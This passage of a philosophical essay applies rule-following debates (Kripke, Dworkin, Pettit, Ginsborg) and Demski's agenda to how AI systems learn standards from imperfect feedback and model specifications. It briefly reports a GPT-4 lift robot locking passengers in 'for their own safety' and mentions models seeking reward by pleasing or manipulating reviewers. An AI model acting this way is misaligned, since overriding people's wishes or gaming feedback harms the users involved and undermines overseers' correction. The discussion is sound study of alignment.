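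Wright does not explain judgement in more basic terms, which limits what he can say to the sceptic. The content of the judgement "I approve what does what the user asked" applies to endlessly many programs. Boghossian objected in 1989 that an account on which judgements determine all content has to assume that the judgements already have content.

Even if we leave the sceptic aside, the evaluator may have no best judgement about working code that nobody can maintain. If she formed one when her manager asked, we would have to decide whether she was reporting an intention she already had or forming a new one. Christopher Gauker suggests that statements about meaning are proposals for how to use words, which help people coordinate where nothing else settles the matter. If her answer is such a proposal, it can settle how she should judge programs from now on, but it does not show that her standard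 already covered such code.

### Dworkin on continuing past decisions

Judges often have to extend a finite record of decisions to a case unlike any in it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the right decision follows from the principles that both fit the past decisions and justify them best. He compared judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of a single book. Each novelist has to continue the story so far and should make the whole novel as good as it can be.

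One of his main examples was *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, a 1982 House of Lords case. About two hours after a car accident, a woman learned that her family had been in it. She went to the hospital, where she saw her injured husband and children and heard that her daughter had died. She sued the drivers for the shock. English courts had compensated people for shock before, but those people had been at the scene or had arrived very soon afterwards.

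The earlier decisions fit both a rule that compensates people only for shock suffered at the scene and a rule that compensates them for any shock a careless driver could reasonably have foreseen. Dworkin thought the first rule drew an arbitrary line that no principle of justice supported, and he favoured rules based on what the driver could have foreseen. He ruled out a third candidate, that the law never compensates emotional injury, because it did not fit those decisions.

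This method can separate rules that simplicity could not. Rules A, B and C all fit the reviewer's verdicts on short programs, so we have to ask which of them best justifies those verdicts:

- Rule A has an obvious justification, since firms and their customers need software that does its job.
- Rule B values the reviewer's satisfaction for its own sake. Someone might defend it by saying that readable code is easier to maintain, but that supports the stricter rule, which requires a program both to work and to satisfy her. It gives no reason to approve readable code that pays the wrong interest.
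- Rule C relies on tests after 1,000 lines. That may be a sensible procedure for a team with too little time to read long programs, but its purpose is to find programs that work. When a fault turns up, the team has no reason to insist that its approval was correct.

Dworkin's method can also handle evaluators who make predictable mistakes. Suppose a less reliable reviewer gives 1,000 verdicts, 30 of which approve programs with leap-year faults. Rule B may match all 1,000 verdicts, while Rule A matches only 970. A learner that counted matches would choose Rule B. Dworkin allowed judges to treat some past decisions as mistakes if the rest of the record supports a better principle, so we could choose Rule A and explain why the 30 approvals were wrong. That explanation has to come from a view about what the verdicts are for, because the impossibility theorems about feedback show that her verdicts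 cannot supply it.

The choice between Rule A and the stricter rule is much less clear, since an accounting firm may have most reason to accept the baffling program and a hospital may have most reason to reject it. If we know which institution the reviewer works for, its needs may settle which rule is right. If she reviews code for both and has never separated the two standards, each rule fits her record perfectly and has a good justification.

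Dworkin expected ties to be very rare in a developed legal system, because a judge can draw on so many statutes, decisions and principles. That reason is weaker for a reviewer whose whole record consists of programs on which the rules agree. Dworkin's critic John Finnis doubted that judges can always weigh fit against justification. He compared the task to finding the English novel that is both the shortest and the most romantic. If fit and justification have no common measure, two continuations could each do better in one respect, with neither better overall.

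"Best" is also a normative word, and the sceptic will ask what fixes its extension. Dworkin accepted that judges have to make moral judgements and denied that anyone could settle moral questions from a neutral position outside morality. People who share that view can argue about which rule is better justified and expect one side to be right. Dworkin's method won't help someone who wants the correct extension of approval to follow from facts about the evaluator alone.

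### Demski's agenda

If the evaluator's verdicts and her account of her own standard can both be wrong, developers need a way to learn from feedback without treating any of it as final. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) proposes a research agenda for this problem. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly in the sense of "should".

His main example is learning a language. Native speakers make mistakes, so correct English isn't just whatever people write. Their judgements about correctness are good but imperfect, and the grammar rules they can state don't cover every case. A child can learn a lot about correct usage from each of these sources, and although none defines it, almost every child learns to speak. Someone can also learn to write better than their teachers.

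Demski wants AI systems to learn from approval in the same way. A system should be able to treat a verdict as strong evidence and later decide it was wrong. It might learn, for example, that a person's feedback gets worse just before lunch. It should also be able to reconsider what feedback meant, since people who say they don't understand something often mean they don't endorse it. When the code reviewer says "I can't follow this" about the baffling program, she may be reporting a limit of her own or objecting to the code.

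The system also needs a method for interpreting her feedback, and that method may be wrong. If it learns a better method from further feedback, it needs a method for that learning too, and so on. This resembles the regress in which every instruction needs another instruction to interpret it. Demski proposes letting the system learn at every level and carry lessons between levels, so that people don't have to teach infinitely many levels separately. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

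People should be able to correct how the system reasons as well as what it concludes. The reviewer could object to a model that reached the right verdict by guessing what she wanted to hear. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains why it would not be enough to have a separate overseer inside the system judge the rest of its reasoning. If nobody can correct the overseer, its errors are permanent.

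Standard learning methods handle such corrections badly. Suppose a system gives a 20% probability to each of three variants of Rule C, which switch to the tests after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 lines, and 40% to Rule A. The reviewer tells it that the first variant is a bad rule. If the system deletes that variant and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, each remaining variant rises from 20% to 25%, although her objection applies equally to them. Demski wants a system to learn what is wrong with the whole family of variants.

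Demski sketched a design built from *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the better options in a set thought to be safe instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In this design, quantilizers would also choose the scoring rules and safe sets that other quantilizers use. In a 2021 assessment, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reported that the design did not meet the requirement for reinterpreting feedback and might not allow people to correct the whole process. They also found none of Demski's suggestions for stopping the regress satisfying, though they did not think a research agenda had to solve it. A system that examines itself depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and they saw no guarantee that different systems would reach the same conclusions.

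The agenda therefore doesn't resolve the regress, but it lets learning begin without a final, perfect rule. That is a gain, since people manage without one too. But suppose two systems receive the same feedback at every level, and one settles on Rule A while the other settles on the stricter rule. Each endorses its own methods, and the reviewer has no more feedback to give. Demski's agenda includes no account of what would make one of them right. The comparison with language may even suggest that neither is, because Jérémy and his co-authors argue that journalism and fiction have different norms and that there is no single ideal of correct English for both to approach.

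Demski takes a side on the question Socrates put to Euthyphro. In *Complete Feedback*, a later post, he points out that trainers using ordinary reinforcement learning cannot rule out the hypothesis "whatever the user will reward is good". He wants them to be able to reject it directly, and to teach the system not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating people. He considers this ability necessary for safety but not sufficient, because trainers must still recognise manipulation and give the right feedback about it.

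The reviewer could tell such a system that her approval isn't what makes a program good. If the system understood her, it would have strong evidence against Rule B that no number of verdicts on short programs could provide. It would still have to ask her whether a good program only has to work or must also be one her colleagues can maintain, and she might not know.

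## Can a community's practice of correction fix it?

The reviewer could ask her colleagues whether a program they can't maintain can be good. They read one another's code, object to one another's approvals, and train recruits. Perhaps the correct extension of her approval depends on this shared practice and not on her alone.

Kripke's own reply to his sceptic, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, also appeals to a community. He offered what he called a *sceptical solution*, which concedes that the fact the sceptic says is missing does not exist and argues that our ordinary practice never needed it. A *straight solution* would produce that fact.

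### When people may say that someone is adding

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke replaces the question of what would make "Jones means addition by 'plus'" true with the questions of when people may properly say it and what good saying it does them. They may say it if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and his mistakes look like slips in a procedure they recognise. If Jones answers 115 when asked for 68 + 57, he has probably forgotten to carry. If he often gives answers like 5, people will stop saying that he means addition.

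Such statements are useful because people rely on one another. For example, a customer who hands over a slip marked "five red apples" needs a grocer who counts the way she does.

On this account, people with similar training simply give similar answers, and Kripke thought that looking for a deeper explanation would bring the paradox back. Each person ultimately answers as she is inclined to, but in a community other people can reject her answer. Someone who had lived alone on an island since birth would have no one to disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

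### Is a community any better off than one person?

Blackburn replied that a community has the same problems as the islander. Its members' combined dispositions are still finite, so their agreed answers fit some function like quus as well as they fit addition. If the islander can't be wrong because whatever seems right to him is right, the community can't be wrong either. The islander can also correct himself by comparing today's answers with marks he made last week. Boghossian adds that we could state the conditions for saying that someone means addition without mentioning other people.

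Kripke can answer the point about finite dispositions, because he never claimed that the community's agreement makes it a fact that Jones means addition. But this answer makes his solution less useful for approval. A team of reviewers could use it to decide when they may call a colleague competent, but not to determine which verdict on a 50,000-line program is correct.

Boghossian and Hattiangadi also argue that denying that there are facts about meaning is self-undermining. The challenge to Glenn's plan to write a fugue applies equally to Kripke's rule that we can say Jones means addition when his answers agree with ours. A sceptic can ask why "agree" doesn't mean "agree on sums below a million, and differ after that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a fact about the speakers could exclude this deviant reading, and under the sceptical solution there are no such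 facts.

George Wilson avoids this objection by accepting that there are facts about what words mean. He thinks the sceptic refutes only the idea that speakers must single out the standard for using a word correctly in advance, so its meaning can still become settled over time.

On Wilson's view, years of approvals and objections might gradually settle the team's standard for code that works but baffles everyone. Michael Kremer objects that this position may collapse into subjectivism. If the team's standard is whatever it ends up applying, the team can't end up applying the wrong one. Miller objects that the sceptic's challenge applies to Wilson's position as well. Even after ten years, the team's record will be finite and will still fit several rules.

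### Teachers and pupils

Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, offers an account on which people really do follow rules, including rules they can't define. He imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow any, and asks which practices would lead them to start. He describes three stages:

1. The creatures become sensitive to patterns, as a pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors of any colour. The pigeon responds to triangles, but it can't think about triangularity or try to judge it better.
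2. They act together. To plan a hunt they must think about kinds of animal, and names for the kinds are useful. Pettit calls one kind a "tigroo". If two hunters disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they may just give up the hunt, since each may be using the word for whatever strikes him as one.
3. They teach one another. Teacher and pupil assume that they are trying to recognise the same pattern, so when they disagree they conclude that one of them has gone wrong. Perhaps one is standing too far away or has poor eyesight.

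In the third stage, the creatures can try to get something right and know that they may fail. Pettit regards this as essential to following a rule. A hunter who disagrees with most of the others will usually defer to them because their judgement is evidence about the animal, not just to keep the peace.

Pettit thinks a whole generation can be wrong, except about a few conventional matters, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box, where the majority can't be. As an example of such an error, he cites a recent suggestion that violet was rare in paintings before the 1860s because people's eyes were less sensitive to it. He therefore holds that people discover rather than invent the properties they track.

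Pettit's account fits the accounting software case well. A colleague who has seen the bank's payments objects to the reviewer's approval, and they realise that she had read only the code. Because he had evidence she lacked, she can accept that she misapplied a standard they share. Pettit's account explains why she should treat his objection as information about the program, not merely as pressure to conform.

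The baffling program is different because everyone on the team may know that it works and that nobody can follow it. If they still disagree, no one is missing any evidence. Pettit lists three ways a community might respond to a dispute it can't resolve. It can set the case aside, each side can suspect that something nobody has noticed is misleading the other, or everyone can conclude that the property has no definite application there, much as some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. He doesn't say how the community could tell which response is right.

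A mistake that everybody makes raises another difficulty. On Pettit's view, something has one of these basic properties if and only if it would appear to have it to competent observers in ideal conditions. So a fault that the whole team misses is still a fault, but only because observers better placed than anyone on the team would see it. As with any idealised evaluator, we then have to ask what makes their conditions ideal.

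### Knowing how to go on

A one-year-old can learn to clap whenever an adult claps, long before she could grasp a rule such as "clap after the other person does". Ginsborg thinks even this child may have some sense that clapping is now the thing to do. Similarly, a pupil can see that 1002 fits after 998 and 1000 without first grasping the rule "add 2". Ginsborg calls this basic kind of correctness *primitive normativity*. On her reading of Wittgenstein, children first come to grasp rules by learning to continue series like this one.

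Kripke assumed that the woman adding 68 and 57 is confident of 125 because she is confident that she meant addition, which is the claim his sceptic attacks. If Ginsborg is right, the woman doesn't need that claim. She can say that 125 is the appropriate answer given how she has used "+" before, whichever rule she was following.

Ginsborg argues that going on from examples doesn't require following even the rule "do the same as before". Children learn the word "same" by going on from examples, she says, so they can't already need the concept to do that. Someone continuing 1, 3, 5, 7 can also be sure that 9 comes next while wondering whether she is doing the same thing at each step.

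Critics object that a pattern of appropriate answers may still fit more than one meaning. If Ginsborg relies on people's dispositions to choose between these meanings, she faces the usual problems of finitude and error. Her account also gives little help with long programs. The reviewer may feel that approving the accounting software is appropriate because nothing about it strikes her as wrong. She may feel drawn both ways about the baffling program, or have no sense of what to do. People react so similarly to pointing gestures and short number series that they can teach one another from a few examples, but there is little reason to expect such agreement about 50,000 lines of code.

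### When nobody can make the correction

Correction requires someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If Jones says that 68 + 57 is 5, anybody who can add can show him his mistake.

If an AI model reviews short programs and its verdicts match the team's, Kripke's test allows the team to say that the model has learned the team's standard. But a model that follows Rule A and a model that follows Rule B would both pass this test, and the team has no reliable verdicts on the long programs, where the two models differ. The sceptical solution therefore doesn't help with uncheckable cases, where developers most need help.

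A group can check more than any one member. Suppose twenty reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of noticing the leap-year fault. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But on average only two will, so a majority vote would almost certainly approve the program. The group benefits only if the reviewers who notice can show the others a wrong interest payment. And if all twenty learned from the same teacher, who never mentioned leap years, they may do no better than one reviewer.

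Some outputs also become checkable later. Customers may complain about their interest after 29 February, and the team can then correct its verdict. That is too late to prevent the first wrong payments, and some faults have effects that nobody will ever trace back to the program.

Philosophers who apply Wittgenstein's later work to AI alignment suggest training systems in much the way people learn shared practices. No list of exceptions can make an instruction complete, so they would show a system how people from different backgrounds carry out instructions in many situations. This could help the system interpret ordinary requests as the people making them would. But the philosophers acknowledge that a truly new situation has no established practice for the system to learn from.

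### Deciding how to go on

A community that has no answer can choose one. Courts must decide cases that no legislator foresaw, and in many countries later courts follow their decisions. Dworkin thought judges can nearly always find a right answer in such cases, but the team's standard may contain none for the baffling program. If so, the reviewers could vote to reject working code that none of them can follow. Programmers would then know what to expect, and developers would have a rule to train their model on.

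But if the vote makes that verdict correct, no verdict on baffling code was correct or mistaken by the team's standard before the vote. A model that had rejected such code for a year would have predicted the team's decision, but its developers could not say that it had already learned the standard.

If the reviewers' vote created the right answer, their agreement would also lose its value as evidence. A vote of eleven to nine would settle the matter as fully as twenty to none. But when there is a right answer to discover, twenty reviewers who independently reach the same verdict give us more reason to believe it than eleven out of twenty do.

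The team could still regret its choice if, for example, a hospital showed that patients had suffered while a working program was on hold for a rewrite. But this would be a criticism of the standard itself, and the team could not discover by applying the standard that it had chosen the wrong one. Likewise, if an AI model wrote the arguments that the reviewers read before voting, they might object to its influence, but they could not say it had led them away from a standard they already held on baffling code.

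A vote can settle which rule the team will follow, but not whether a particular program satisfies it. If the team votes for Rule A, the accounting software still miscalculates interest without the reviewers knowing. A vote helps with the baffling program because everyone knows the relevant facts and only the standard is unsettled.

### Gaps in written specifications

AI companies make some of these decisions in a *constitution* or *model specification*, a document that describes how a company wants its models to behave and that developers use in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents leave unsettled.

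The researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and used language models to write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests. The researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, and found that most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

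Models from different companies might disagree because their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also examined five OpenAI models that shared one published specification. Three models acted as judges, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of requests where their answers differed widely. When five very different answers all fail, the specification may be at fault. The researchers found principles that contradicted one another in such cases.

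The judges also often disagreed about what the specification required. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three judges scored 0.42. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. Some of this disagreement may reflect the limits of the 2025 models used as judges, but the researchers traced much of it to different readings of the text.

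Training continues even if no one has resolved these ambiguities. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing work by Buyl and colleagues, points out that annotators and training algorithms have to choose between conflicting or vague principles when they rank outputs. In doing so, they extend the company's standard to new cases that the company may never have considered.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare this process with law in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked GPT-4 to play a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger told it about a deadly epidemic and a strict lockdown. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. But locking them in might itself count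 as an injury, depending on how we read the word.

Legal systems have ways to limit such disagreements. Courts follow earlier rulings, government agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, and judges can strike down laws that are too vague to guide anyone. He and colleagues argue that AI training mostly lacks comparable safeguards. They tested rewriting ambiguous rules so that interpreters would disagree less, and telling interpreters which method of interpretation to use. Both safeguards made a panel's judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

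Greater consistency makes a model easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the panel has found what the original rule required. Suppose the code reviewers replace "approve maintainable code" with "approve code that two team members can explain". Interpreters will probably agree more often, because whoever wrote the new rule chose an answer to a question the old one left open. Interpreters might also agree that banking software must calculate interest correctly and still approve the program with the leap-year fault.
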